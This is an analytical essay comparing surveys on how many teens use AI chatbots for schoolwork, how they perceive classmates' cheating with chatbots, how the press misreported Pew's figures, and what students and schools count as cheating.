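The highest figure in recent news coverage, and the hardest to trace, is that four out of five teens use chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. It comes from Chatterjee (2026), *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, an NPR radio story from 28 October 2026. NPR's written story two days later, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), named two surveys, one by Common Sense Media and one by the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity.

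Two 2026 reports give figures close to four in five for AI use, but neither figure measures use for schoolwork. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which reports another Common Sense Media census, found that 77% of teens had ever used AI in their free time. In July, The Jed Foundation (2026) reported that four in five students in its survey had used AI for any purpose, and that more than half had used it for academics.

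The Jed Foundation is the likelier source, since its survey covered both schoolwork and emotional support and its July figure matches exactly. If so, "four out of five" was the share of all students surveyed who had used AI at all, not the share who had used it for schoolwork. This is an inference, though, and the figure shouldn't be quoted as a measure of schoolwork use.

NPR's written story doesn't repeat it. According to the story, 90% of the 5,500 students had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for companionship or in times of stress. It is unclear whether that means nearly two-thirds of all the students or of the 90%. If it means the 90%, the share of all students would be a little under 60%.

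The 90% for chatbots is also higher than the July figure for "some type of AI", which should include chatbots and so be at least as high. The Jed Foundation finished collecting its data in April, so a change in students' habits can't explain the difference. The foundation may have counted users differently in its final analysis.

The Jed Foundation's figures describe students in 21 schools and school districts enrolled in its own programmes, surveyed between October 2025 and April 2026, not American students in general. Schools that sign up for a mental health programme may differ from others in ways that affect AI use, and the larger sample (5,500 students, compared with Pew's 1,458) does not correct for that.

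The table below sets the surveys side by side.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (McClain and colleagues) | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17, from a random panel, via parents | Ever used a chatbot for help with schoolwork | 54% of all teens |
| RAND, reported by eSchool News | December 2025 | Students, including college students | AI for homework | Use rose |
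| The Jed Foundation | October 2025 to April 2026 | Over 5,500 middle and high school students, in schools enrolled in its programmes | AI for academics | More than half |
| Common Sense Media, AI census | 18 to 26 March 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, from a panel, via parents | Any AI for schoolwork or homework | 85% of AI users, or about 73% of all children |
| Common Sense Media and NORC, reported by Murphy | April to May 2026 | Over 1,000 teens, nationally representative | AI for schoolwork | 70% of teens |
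| Common Sense Media, media census, reported by Youth AI Safety Institute | Published October 2026 | 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, nationally representative | AI in free time (not schoolwork) | 65% of all children, 77% of teens |

### Why the results differ so much

The gap between Pew's 54% and the AI census's 73% is larger than it looks, because the census included children as young as nine. The next table breaks the census down by age, and its last column multiplies the share who use any AI by the share of those users who use it for schoolwork.

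| Age | Use chatbots (%) | Use any AI (%) | AI users who use it for schoolwork (%) | All children who use AI for schoolwork (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 58 | 81 | 74 | 60 |
| 13 to 15 | 71 | 89 | 91 | 81 |
| 16 to 17 | 77 | 92 | 94 | 86 |
| 9 to 17 | 67 | 86 | 85 | 73 |

If each year of age is about equally represented, the figure for 13- to 17-year-olds is about 83%. The difference from Pew for the same age group is therefore 29 points, and including the younger children made it look a third smaller. Within Pew's age range, older students also use AI more. In 2024, 31% of 11th and 12th graders had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 20% of seventh and eighth graders.

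Most of the 29-point difference probably comes from what counted as AI. Common Sense Media showed children a definition that included chatbots, the AI summaries at the top of search results, image generators, learning tools such as Khanmigo and writing assistants such as Grammarly. Under this definition, a student who googles the causes of the French Revolution and reads the summary has used AI for schoolwork, perhaps without meaning to. Search summaries were the most widely used form of AI in the census, at 75%, ahead of chatbots at 67%.

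The chatbot column gives a rough estimate of how much the definition matters. About 73% of 13- to 17-year-olds in the census had used chatbots, so even if all of them had used one for schoolwork, 10 of the 83 points would still come from teens who use only other kinds of AI. The true number is probably higher, since not every chatbot user gets schoolwork help from one. If 85% of chatbot users did so in March 2026, as in Pew's survey, about 62% of teens would have used a chatbot for schoolwork. The wider definition would then account for about 21 of the 29 points. The other 8 would be the combined effect of everything else, including the five months between the surveys, the different panels and the sampling error in both.

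The figures depend just as much on how often a child must use AI to be counted. The census asked how often children use AI for schoolwork and counted every answer above never. Of the AI users, 48% used it for schoolwork at least once a week, including 21% who did so daily. Among all the children surveyed, 73% ever use AI for schoolwork, 41% do so at least weekly and 18% do so daily, and a headline about "kids using AI for homework" could use any of these three figures.

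Pew and Common Sense Media report surprisingly similar rates of daily use. Pew found that 28% of teens used chatbots every day for any purpose, and the Common Sense census found that 29% used AI every day. The similarity may be partly luck, given the different dates and definitions. But it would make sense if the census's wider definition mostly adds occasional users, such as teens who sometimes notice a search summary but wouldn't say they use AI.

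Differences in method can change results substantially, even within one organisation. The NORC survey found that 70% of teens used AI for schoolwork, 13 points below the census estimate of 83% from a month or two earlier. The gap is too big to be sampling error, and that many teens can hardly have stopped using AI over a few weeks in spring. One possible cause is that the surveys counted the least frequent users differently. In the census, 12% of AI users used it for schoolwork less than once a month, or about 10% of all the children. If teens like these answered no in the NORC survey, that would account for most of the gap.

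The survey date also affects the results, but its effect is the hardest to isolate because no two of these national surveys asked the same question at different times. Differences in age range can also hide a change over time. The "nearly 2 out of 3" in the headline of NPR's written story is close to the 64% that Pew found a year earlier, but NPR's figure covers ages 9 to 17. Among teens alone, the media census found 77%, 13 points more than Pew. Some of that difference is probably growth, although the census question also differed from Pew's because it was about free time and counted AI companions.

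### Direction and level

The evidence that use has risen is strong. Pew's figure doubled between 2023 and 2024 using the same question, and the new wording cannot plausibly explain all of the rise that followed. RAND's survey also suggests that use has risen. The later national surveys reported higher figures than Pew's, but their broader definitions would have produced higher figures even if use had not changed.

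The surveys are much less precise about what share of teens use AI for schoolwork. In every national survey with a usable figure, more than half had done so, so it is safe to say "most teens". A more exact figure depends on whether "AI" means only chatbots or includes other tools. For chatbots, Pew's 54% is the only direct national measurement here, and the rough estimate of 62% for spring 2026 rests on an assumption about Pew's ratio. For AI in the broad sense, the 2026 figures are 70% and about 83%, which differ mostly because of method. Pew's 54% probably understates the current share of teens using AI for schoolwork, because it is more than a year old and leaves out tools other than chatbots.

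## What teens said about cheating at their school

Pew asked teens about cheating by other students, but the published questions don't cover whether the teens had cheated themselves.

Pew asked the 1,256 teens who had heard of chatbots and were not homeschooled how often, "as far as you know", students at their school use AI chatbots "to cheat on their schoolwork". It did not define cheating, so teens used their own definitions. It reversed the order of the frequency options for some of them. The table shows the results reported by McClain and colleagues on both bases.

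| Students at their school use chatbots to cheat | All teens (%) | Teens asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely often | 13 | 15 |
| Very often | 21 | 24 |
| Somewhat often | 25 | 28 |
| Rarely | 10 | 12 |
| Never | 3 | 4 |
| Not sure | 15 | 17 |
| Not asked | 12 | – |
| **At least somewhat often (first three rows)** | **59** | **67** |

The 59% in the headlines is a share of all teens, including the 12% who were not asked the question. About 5% of teens had not heard of chatbots, so the other 7% or so were homeschooled and had no school to report on. Without the homeschooled teens, the figure is about 63%. Among teens who gave an opinion instead of answering "not sure", it is about 81%.

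The answer choices also affect the results. Three of the five frequencies contain the word "often", and none like "sometimes" falls between "somewhat often" and "rarely". A teen who thinks a few classmates cheat now and then has to pick one of those two. "Somewhat often" was the most common answer, so the 59% depends a good deal on which one those teens picked. The 34% who said "extremely" or "very" often is a safer measure of how many teens think cheating is common.

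McClain and colleagues describe the 59% as teens who think cheating happens "at least sometimes", which is weaker than any of the three answers they combined to get that figure. They also write that many teens think such cheating "has become a regular feature of student life". "Regular" is a reasonable paraphrase of "often", but "has become" implies a change, and Pew has no earlier published results for this question to compare.

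### Why schoolwork users report more cheating

Among teens who use chatbots for schoolwork, 76% said students at their school cheat with chatbots at least somewhat often. Pew gives no figure for other teens, but we can calculate that it is about 39%. Schoolwork users are 54% of teens, so they account for 41 points (54% × 76%) of the 59% of all teens who said this. The other 18 points come from the remaining 46% of teens (18 ÷ 46 ≈ 39%).

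That 39% is too low as a measure of what those teens think, because many of them were never asked the question. If everyone Pew left out was a non-user, the non-users who did answer make up 34% of all teens, and 18 ÷ 34 is about 53%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since some homeschooled teens surely use chatbots for schoolwork. Even at 53%, the gap between the two groups is 23 points.

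The other teens may not think cheating is rarer. On the same assumption, 16 of their 34 points are left for "rarely", "never" and "not sure". Since 15% of all teens answered "not sure", nearly all of those 16 points could be "not sure" answers. That is the extreme case, and nobody outside Pew can tell how close it is to the truth, because Pew hasn't published the "not sure" answers separately for users and non-users.

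Teens who use chatbots for schoolwork may simply see more cheating. They swap tips with friends and probably find it easier to recognise a chatbot's prose in a classmate's essay. If so, they should also be less likely to answer "not sure", which Pew could check.

Teens may also judge others by themselves. *From belief to deceit*, Mason, Wiley and Ames's study of what negotiators expect of other people's ethics, found evidence of both projection and pessimism. A teen who has copied a chatbot's answers might assume that others do too. This would explain less of the gap if most teens who use chatbots for schoolwork don't consider their own use cheating.

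Or they may attend schools where chatbot use, and cheating with it, really is more common. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont and found that groups who used AI more also gave higher estimates of their peers' use. But the estimates varied much less than actual use. Across groups defined by gender, race and type of high school, the share using AI at least occasionally ranged from 53% to 81%, while average estimates of peers' use ranged from 63% to 69%.

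Believing that everyone cheats could also lead teens to use chatbots to keep up. In a Dartmouth survey of US college students (2026), 39% said they felt they had to use AI because their peers did. The figure was 40% among Dartmouth undergraduates, but only 14% among incoming students who had not yet arrived.

Pew's data can't separate these explanations. The useful test is whether users and non-users at the same school disagree about cheating there, but a national sample of 1,458 teens will include very few schoolmates. Greater exposure seems the most likely main cause, because it doesn't require the teens or their schools to be unusual, but the other explanations probably contribute.

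### Why the 59% doesn't show how many students cheat

Even if few students cheat, most teens may know someone who does. Suppose 5% of students cheat with chatbots, and each teen knows the homework habits of 50 classmates. If the students who cheat are spread at random, there is about an 8% chance (0.95^50) that none of those 50 classmates cheat. So about 92% of teens would know at least one student who cheats.

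The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Share of students who cheat | Teen knows 10 classmates' habits | 25 classmates | 50 classmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% know a cheat | 22% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |

In real schools, students who cheat cluster together because friends share shortcuts. Some teens will therefore know several of them and others none, which lowers these percentages. Gossip raises the percentages, because everyone in a grade may hear about one student who got caught.

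Pew asked teens how often students at their school cheat, not how many do, so a teen who knows one cheat would not necessarily say that cheating happens often. A school with fewer cheats can also have more cheating. If 50 students in a school of 1,000 each cheat once a week, there are about ten incidents every school day, and a student there could honestly answer "very often." If 500 students at another school each cheat once a year, there are only about three incidents a day, even though ten times as many students cheat.

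### How well students judge one another

In large surveys, college students report far more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. The Dartmouth survey is the most detailed of these. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, the economists who ran it, describe the results in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (2026). It included a nationally weighted sample of 1,003 students at four-year colleges, surveyed in September 2026. The figures below are from Whitford (2026), *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*.

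| Use of AI | Do it themselves (%) | Say their peers do it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste AI text with little editing or reflection | 8 | 50 |
| Get problem set answers without taking time to understand them | 11 | 49 |
| Draft essays | 23 | 54 |
| Summarise assigned readings | 39 | 60 |
| Create outlines for papers or projects | 35 | 50 |
| Explain difficult concepts | 61 | 58 |

The gap between what students said about their own habits and what they guessed about their peers' is widest for the least respectable uses and disappears for the most respectable one. The researchers asked students about their peers before asking about their own habits.

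Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think some of the gap is cheating that students won't admit to, but that students may also overestimate how often their peers cheat. Both columns could also be right. Dartmouth describes the 49% as the share of students who think their peers take problem set answers from AI. If 11% of students do this, a student who knows the habits of ten classmates has about a 69% chance of knowing at least one who does, so half of all students could truthfully say that peers do it.

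The researchers recognise a version of this problem. According to Whitford, they say they can't rule out that students are reporting the "single worst observed behavior" among many peers. They counter that the columns match for several helpful uses. This is a good argument, because if students said yes whenever a single classmate did something, nearly all of them would have said that peers use AI to explain concepts, and only 58% did. It isn't conclusive, though, because students are more likely to hear about a classmate copying an essay than about one asking a chatbot to explain a concept.

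A survey at the University of Chicago has a similar weakness. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% of 338 undergraduates said they used AI, while 90% believed that the average student on campus did. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student does use it, and the 90% are right. The Hechinger Report instead suggests that students under-report their own use, overestimate their peers' use, or both. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* says the survey also asked how many days a week students use AI, and comparing those answers would avoid the problem.

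That defence doesn't work for the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, in which 20% of students said they always or usually use AI and 74% believed that their peers use it that often. If only a fifth of students are frequent users, the typical student isn't one. So either many students misjudge their peers or many understate their own use. The university treated the 20% as accurate when it put the finding under the heading "Overestimates of Peer Use and Misuse of AI".

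Students can be quite accurate about how common AI use is in general. Contractor and Reyes asked Middlebury students what share of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and the average guess was 64.5%. Among the same students, 62.0% used AI at least occasionally. Individual guesses varied widely, so the average was much more accurate than most of them. The questions also differed slightly, because students' own use could include non-academic purposes.

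Whether students overestimate or underestimate their peers' AI use can depend on what counts as use. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) concludes that computing and engineering students underestimated it, because 75% used AI on homework at least occasionally and only half guessed that the share was that high. But just 32% reported moderate or very frequent use, and by that measure the 85% who thought at least half of their peers used AI for homework guessed too high.

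All these studies compare guesses with self-reports, which may be wrong too. Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad avoided this problem in *Beliefs versus Reality* by using games that let them work out the true rate of lying. In most of the games, people silently guessed a number, watched a die roll and earned a small bonus if they said they had guessed correctly. If 600 people play, about 100 should guess correctly by luck. If 250 claim to have won, about 150 of the 500 who guessed wrong must have lied, or 30%, though nobody can tell which ones.

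The researchers also asked players what share of other people would lie. Across 31 comparisons, the average guess was 13.6 percentage points too high (Dolan, 2026, *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*). About a quarter of the players guessed too low. A separate group of 285 managers guessed 55% on average, about 25 points above the true rate.

This is the best evidence here that people overestimate cheating, because it doesn't rely on anyone admitting to it. The players were recruited online in the United States and were guessing about strangers, whereas teenagers know a lot more about their classmates. But Pew asked about the whole school, and most students at a large high school barely know one another. Fish and Hura (2013), in *Student's perceptions of plagiarism*, found that college students generally overestimate how common plagiarism is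 at their school and blame most of it on students they don't know.

The teens Pew surveyed may well have overestimated cheating too, but there is no way to correct the 59% for it. Subtracting the 13.6 points would be meaningless, because they are an error in guesses about the share of people who lie, and the teens in Pew's survey didn't guess a share.

### The case for asking about other people

A large advantage of asking students about their peers is that they don't have to admit to anything themselves. Students in a second University of Chicago survey said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do coursework on their own, and one thought that others hid it for fear of expulsion. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked about peers for this reason in *Underreporting of AI use*. Pew's teens had even more reason to be careful about what they said about themselves,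 since a parent may have been watching.

Self-reports can miss a lot of cheating. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto found almost three times as much AI cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates with an indirect method as with direct questions. If American students hid as much, the share who pasted in AI text in the Dartmouth survey would be about 24%, rather than the 8% who admitted it. Applying a result from one country to another is rough, but it suggests that concealment could explain a good part of the gap between 8% and 50%, though less than half.

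Students may also judge classmates more strictly than themselves. *Why Do Students Cheat?* describes interviews with undergraduates about their own past cheating, most of whom had not at first recognised what they did as cheating. A teen could therefore honestly report a lot of cheating at school but none of their own, even if everyone was doing much the same thing. Peer reports would catch some behaviour that self-reports miss, but only if classmates see it and consider it cheating.

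What students report about their peers also shows what they believe is normal, and that belief has consequences even when it is wrong. In the Dartmouth survey's national sample, 70% of students said AI had made take-home work unfair. The Hechinger Report compares the situation with heavy drinking, which students also tend to overestimate among their peers. Some public health officials say heavy drinking declined after colleges began publicising that most students drink moderately.

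Dartmouth recommends doing something similar for AI by telling students what their peers report about their own use. This could relieve some of the pressure to keep up. But the drinking campaigns relied on the published figures being roughly right. If far more than 8% of students paste in AI text, a college that advertises the 8% figure will misinform its students, and some of them will know the figure is too low.

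Pew's 59% figure is useful as a measure of how teens see their schools. A teacher can reasonably assume that many students think their classmates are cheating, and that some of those who don't cheat feel disadvantaged. Other evidence is needed to determine how many students actually cheat.

### How the press reported the answers

Several news stories got the answers wrong, mostly by mixing up the categories. In the Education Week story *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?*, Prothero (2026) writes that a third of students say this kind of cheating happens "extremely often". The correct figure is 13%. The story's figure matches the 34% who said either "extremely often" or "very often". Education Week corrected the story in April to say that Pew had conducted the survey, but this mistake remains.

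The New York Times story that The Star reprinted makes a different mistake. It says that nearly 60% of teens thought students cheated "very often" or "somewhat often", but those two answers add up to only 46%. The nearly 60% total also includes teens who answered "extremely often", so a reader might wrongly think those teens were an additional group. Small uses the same wording.

Small's headline goes further, with 60% of American teens saying AI cheating is now "normal" at their school. Pew didn't ask whether cheating was normal. The word could mean that cheating is common, which is close to what teens said, or that students find it acceptable, which Pew published nothing about. The 60% would include a teen who is angry that classmates cheat "extremely often." Small also attributes the phrase "a regular feature of student life" to teens, but it comes from Pew's summary.

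eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* errs in the other direction. It reports that 76% of schoolwork users said students at their school "occasionally" use chatbots to cheat, when all of them had chosen one of the three "often" answers. Pew's own "at least sometimes" may be to blame.

Unlike most of the coverage, the New York Times story notes that Pew did not ask teens about having a chatbot write an essay or produce other work for them, which is the kind of cheating teachers have warned about. This is true of every question Pew has published. Teens who said cheating was common may have been thinking of whole essays written by ChatGPT, or of a friend who checked her algebra with it, and Pew's question doesn't distinguish between them.

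## What teens count as cheating, and what their schools' rules say

In the survey questions it published, Pew did not ask teens what counts as cheating. McClain and colleagues mention "what counts as cheating" only in passing, as a problem for teachers. Education Week took up the question of when a chatbot's help becomes cheating on 3 March, a week after Pew published its February report. In that article, Prothero went through Pew's results on schoolwork and then turned to Michael Robb, the head of research at Common Sense Media. Teens did not supply the answer, although the headline ends with "If You Ask Them".

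Robb answered that nobody has a good way to separate cheating from responsible use yet. Schools don't necessarily have policies that distinguish the two, so "kids are just filling in the gaps themselves", and some may misuse chatbots without thinking of it as cheating. This was Robb's suspicion, but surveys can check parts of it, such as whether students know their schools' rules and which uses they consider cheating.

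Robb also described watching his teenage son use ChatGPT on a math problem. The chatbot broke the solution into steps, as a good tutor might, but it may also have been spoon-feeding him. Robb couldn't tell how much of this help his son needed. A teacher who sees only the finished worksheet has very little evidence to judge by, since even a researcher in this field who watched it happen was unsure.

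### How teens judge different tasks

Pew came closest to asking teens what they count as cheating in its 2023 and 2024 surveys, which asked, "Do you think it's acceptable for students to use ChatGPT for…" and listed researching new topics, solving math problems and writing essays in random order. Pew asked only teens who had heard of ChatGPT, 966 in 2023 and 1,056 in 2024. The table combines the toplines from Pew Research Center (2023) and Pew Research Center (2025) with the 2024 math figures in AI for Education's *New Pew Study Reveals Growing Teen ChatGPT Use*.

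| Use of ChatGPT | Acceptable, 2023 (%) | Acceptable, 2024 (%) | Not acceptable, 2023 (%) | Not acceptable, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching new topics | 69 | 68 | 13 | 12 |
| Solving math problems | 39 | 37 | 36 | 36 |
| Writing essays | 20 | 23 | 57 | 54 |

Pew Research Center's article on the 2024 survey reports the same answers as shares of all teens, so its figures are lower, at 54% for research, 29% for math and 18% for essays.

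Teens' views barely changed between the two surveys, although the share who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled. No figure in the table changed by more than three points, and changes that small could easily be chance. The growth in use doesn't seem to have come from a general loosening of standards.

In 2023, Pew Research Center found that teens who had heard more about ChatGPT were more accepting of it. Among those who had heard a lot, 54% said it was acceptable to use it for math problems, compared with 32% of those who had heard a little. Familiarity may make teens more tolerant, or those who already approve of ChatGPT may be more likely to seek it out.

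A teen can call a use of ChatGPT "not acceptable" without considering it cheating. In 2023, for example, a teen might have objected to using it for math because it got the answers wrong. RAND asked about cheating directly in a December 2025 survey and published the results on 17 March in *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026). The 1,214 respondents were aged 12 to 29, according to MeriTalk SLG, and belong to the American Youth Panel, which RAND surveys repeatedly.

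The figures below come from CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, except the one for writing, which comes from a University of Virginia post, *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026).

| Use of AI | What students said |
|---|---|
| Understanding an assignment | 80% said it was not cheating |
| Brainstorming ideas | 72% said it was not cheating |
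| Looking up facts | 67% said it was not cheating |
| Writing | Half said "it depends" |
| Getting answers to homework | 45% said it was cheating |

A minority of students, 45%, said that using AI to get answers is cheating. The other 55% said something else, presumably "it depends" in many cases. Education Week's story on the survey, Prothero (2026), *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, says that a majority did not consider AI use cheating on most tasks and calls getting answers "the one exception", which readers could easily take to mean that most students consider it cheating. Writing is a partial exception too, because if half of students said "it depends", no more than half can have said it was fine. Students broadly agreed that some uses are not cheating, but agreed much less about which uses are.

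The 45% in RAND's report also combines school and college students, so it isn't a figure for teens alone. The two groups' views could differ a lot. If the groups were the same size, for example, 35% of school students and 55% of college students would average to 45%.

The RAND results help explain why Pew's teens split so evenly on math. Like Pew's 2025 question about math help, "solving math problems" covers both explanations and answers, and about a quarter of the teens weren't sure whether it was acceptable. RAND asked about understanding and answers separately, and students judged them very differently. Many of Pew's teens may have agreed with each other about both uses but been thinking of different ones when they answered.

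In both surveys, students are less tolerant of chatbot use when the output is closer to what they hand in. Background research may not show up in an essay at all, while a chatbot's answer can be copied straight onto a worksheet. If the teens Pew surveyed in 2025 held roughly the same views, the 59% who thought cheating with chatbots was fairly common at their school probably meant copied answers and essays more than brainstorming.

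### Judging AI use as a whole

Common Sense Media asked a much blunter question in November 2025. *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments* (Klein, 2026) reports that 52% of teens called using AI for school assignments innovative and said schools should encourage it, while 34% called it unethical and said it should carry consequences. Among parents, 32% chose innovative and 52% chose unethical. Lake Research Partners interviewed 1,100 children aged 12 to 17 and, separately, 1,244 parents, and Common Sense published the results on 9 March.

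Many teens seem to think that brainstorming with a chatbot is fine and copying from it is wrong, but none of the options fits that view well. Each option also combines a moral judgment with a policy. Some teens may consider AI use unethical without wanting anyone punished, or see nothing wrong with it but not want schools to promote it. The results are evidence that parents are more suspicious than teens, but they are weaker evidence of what either group would allow.

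Parents look more relaxed in Pew's survey than in Common Sense's. In the autumn of 2025, 58% of parents told Pew they would be OK with their teen getting help with schoolwork from a chatbot, and 64% with their teen using one to summarise an article or book (Fortune, 2026). The surveys were only weeks apart, so parents are unlikely to have changed their minds. Pew asked parents about "help" for their own child, while Common Sense asked about assignments in general. A parent can be glad that a chatbot explains osmosis to their child and still think it unethical for students to do their assignments with AI.

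Parents' advice about AI also seems to depend on their income. RAND surveyed about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teens for Diliberti (2026), *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same*, and found that higher-income parents gave their teens more encouragement to use AI than lower-income parents did. Two students may therefore arrive in the same class with different ideas of what is normal.

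### Three tests, one math problem

People who disagree about whether something is cheating are often applying different tests. Some ask whether the student did something the teacher had forbidden. Others ask whether the student passed off someone else's work as their own, which is the usual objection to plagiarism. Still others ask whether the student skipped the thinking that the teacher meant the task to produce.

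The thinking test is the least familiar of these definitions of cheating, but it underlies much of the worry about chatbots. In *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most*, Schwartz (2026) uses the term "cognitive off-loading" for cutting mental effort to almost nothing, and warns that students could "cheat themselves out of an education". In one example, observers from the nonprofit Instruction Partners visited 32 classrooms in seven states. The group's lead researcher described students who googled a question and pasted in the AI summary as their answer, usually without reading it.

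Suppose an algebra teacher sets this problem: a rectangular garden has a perimeter of 40 metres and an area of 96 square metres, so how long are its sides? Two neighbouring sides must add up to 20 metres. If one is x, the other is 20 − x, and

x(20 − x) = 96, or x² − 20x + 96 = 0.

The left side factors into (x − 8)(x − 12), so the sides are 8 and 12 metres.

The table applies the tests to five ways a student might use a chatbot on this problem, assuming the teacher has said "no AI on homework".

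| What the student does | Breaks the rule? | Passes off work as her own? | Skips the thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the chatbot's solution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies it and writes "from ChatGPT" at the top | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has the chatbot lay out the steps, then works through them | Yes | Partly | Depends on the purpose |
| Studies a similar problem the chatbot has solved, then does this one alone | Yes | No | Mostly not |
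| Solves it alone, then asks the chatbot to check | Yes | No | No |

Plain copying counts as cheating under all three tests, which may be why getting answers drew the most objections in RAND's survey. For everything else, at least one test gives a different result from the others.

The rule test is the easiest to apply, but under a total ban it doesn't distinguish between a student who uses a chatbot to check her answer and one who copies the chatbot's. It also can't be used if the teacher never set a rule. The authorship test works better for essays than for math, because an essay is supposed to be in the student's own words, while a math problem has the same answer whoever solves it. That could be another reason teens are harder on essays. A student who credits ChatGPT for the whole solution also passes the authorship test, because she has been honest about who did the work, even though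 she hasn't learned any algebra.

Robb's son is closest to the third row, which is the hardest to judge. The difficult part of the garden problem for many students is seeing that two sides add up to 20 and turning that into an equation. Schwartz told Education Week that working out the first step is a "tiny moment of friction" in which students have to draw on what they know, and that even a beautiful explanation from AI removes it. On that view, a student who follows the chatbot's steps skips the most valuable part. But if the teacher assigned the problem as factoring practice and the chatbot supplied only the equation, the student has done what the teacher wanted.

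Applying the thinking test requires knowing what the task was for, and teachers don't always say. The answer also depends on the student, as Robb noticed. A girl who has been stuck for half an hour may learn more from a set of steps than from another half hour without help.

Students' answers on brainstorming cast doubt on the University of Virginia post's suggestion that they already have an intuitive version of the thinking test, separating uses where AI does the thinking from uses where it helps them think. Coming up with ideas is a large part of the thinking in most essays, and Schwartz's concern about first steps applies to it directly, yet 72% of students said that using AI for it isn't cheating. The authorship test explains this better, because a student who borrows an idea can still write every sentence herself. In the same survey, 67% said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical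 thinking, so many students evidently believe that a use of AI can harm their thinking without being cheating.

Some students worry about what counts as cheating. Lily Brown, a college sophomore interviewed by Fortune (2025), used ChatGPT to outline essays and to summarise philosophy readings that "felt like a different language". She wondered whether either use was cheating, and whether it was cheating to ask for improvements to an essay in her own words. Her courses have rules such as not using AI "to write essays and to form thoughts". Outlining an essay arguably counts as forming thoughts, but so does explaining a difficult paragraph, and a student who took the rule literally could hardly use a chatbot at all.

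### What students know about the rules

Surveys differ widely on how many schools have rules, mainly because they offer students different answer choices. In RAND's survey, about a third of middle and high school students said their school had a schoolwide rule on AI and homework. The rest said there was no rule, they didn't know, or it depended on the teacher.

A month earlier, the University of Southern California had surveyed 348 teens, and far more of them reported school rules on AI. psychoftech's *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway* reports that about a third said their school banned AI completely, and another half said it had rules on when students could use it. Together, more than eight in ten reported a rule of some kind. Over half also said that different teachers had different rules. A student whose teachers differ could truthfully tell RAND that it depends on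 the teacher and tell USC that their school has rules, which would account for much of the gap between the two surveys.

Common Sense Media's spring 2026 survey is more useful here because it asked whether there were rules and whether teens understood them.

| Teen's description of the school's AI rules | Share of teens (%) |
|---|---|
| Students may use AI, and the teen understands the rules | 33 |
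| The school bans AI | 23 |
| The teen doesn't know or doesn't understand the rules | 35 |
| The school doesn't seem to have any | 9 |

More than half of teens could therefore state a rule, although some may have had it wrong. The 35% combines teens who weren't sure, teens who had heard of rules but didn't know what they were, and teens who knew they could use AI but didn't understand the conditions. The 9% also matter for Robb's argument, because they have to decide for themselves. Together, these groups make up 44% of teens, which is good support for the claim that many students have gaps to fill.

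Students can still have rules when schools leave AI policy to individual teachers, although the University of Virginia post says this amounts to having "no real rules at all". A student whose chemistry teacher bans chatbots has a rule in chemistry, even if her English teacher encourages them. But she has to remember several sets of rules, and may honestly mix them up. In the Common Sense survey, 52% of teens said most of their teachers had similar rules, while 28% said the rules varied a lot.

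Educators seem to overestimate how much students have heard about using AI responsibly. Klein cites an EdWeek Research Center survey in which 78% of educators said that high school students in their district receive lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. In the Common Sense survey, only 44% of teens said a teacher had ever discussed when they should and shouldn't use AI for schoolwork. However, the two surveys asked different questions, and a district can offer lessons that many of its students never attend. Many parents may be unable to explain the rules to their children, since 55% of the adults in the USC survey, most of them parents, were unsure what the school's rules were.

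News stories sometimes treat the share of students who know of a policy as the share of schools that have one. DeJager (2026) claims in the headline of *84% of students use AI for homework* that only 3 in 10 schools have rules for it. RAND's figure of about 30% can't support that claim, because it is the share of students who reported a schoolwide policy. A school may well have a policy in a handbook that few of its students have opened.

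### Whether rules change what students do

In RAND's survey, only 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permitted AI for homework, according to K-12 Dive. Yet 46% of middle schoolers used it for homework, as did 60% of high schoolers according to Education Week, or 63% according to K-12 Dive. So at least 37% of middle schoolers and 53% of high schoolers used AI for homework but did not say their school permitted it. Many of them were not breaking a rule, because they had a teacher's permission or there was no rule against it.

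The USC survey compared teens at schools with and without AI bans more directly, and found about the same amount of use in both groups. Two-thirds of the teens used AI for schoolwork, and those at schools with a ban were just as likely to use it to generate writing for homework. This is weak evidence that bans have no effect, because only about 115 of the teens reported a ban. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is therefore at least 10 percentage points, which is too large to detect the effect of a ban that kept one student in twenty from using AI. Teens who break a ban also have a reason to hide it, which would make bans look more effective than they are.

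In RAND's results, by contrast, students used AI more heavily if their school allowed it and they weren't worried about their critical thinking. But this is a correlation. Schools may have relaxed their rules because so many students were already using AI, and students who use AI a lot may be more likely to find out that they are allowed to.

USC asked teens how often their friends use AI for schoolwork "even when they are not supposed to". Over 40% said most or all of their friends do, and about 70% said at least some do. Unlike Pew's question about cheating, this one specifies the standard for teens to use, which is whether the AI use is allowed. Their answers still depend on what they know about their friends' habits and the rules.

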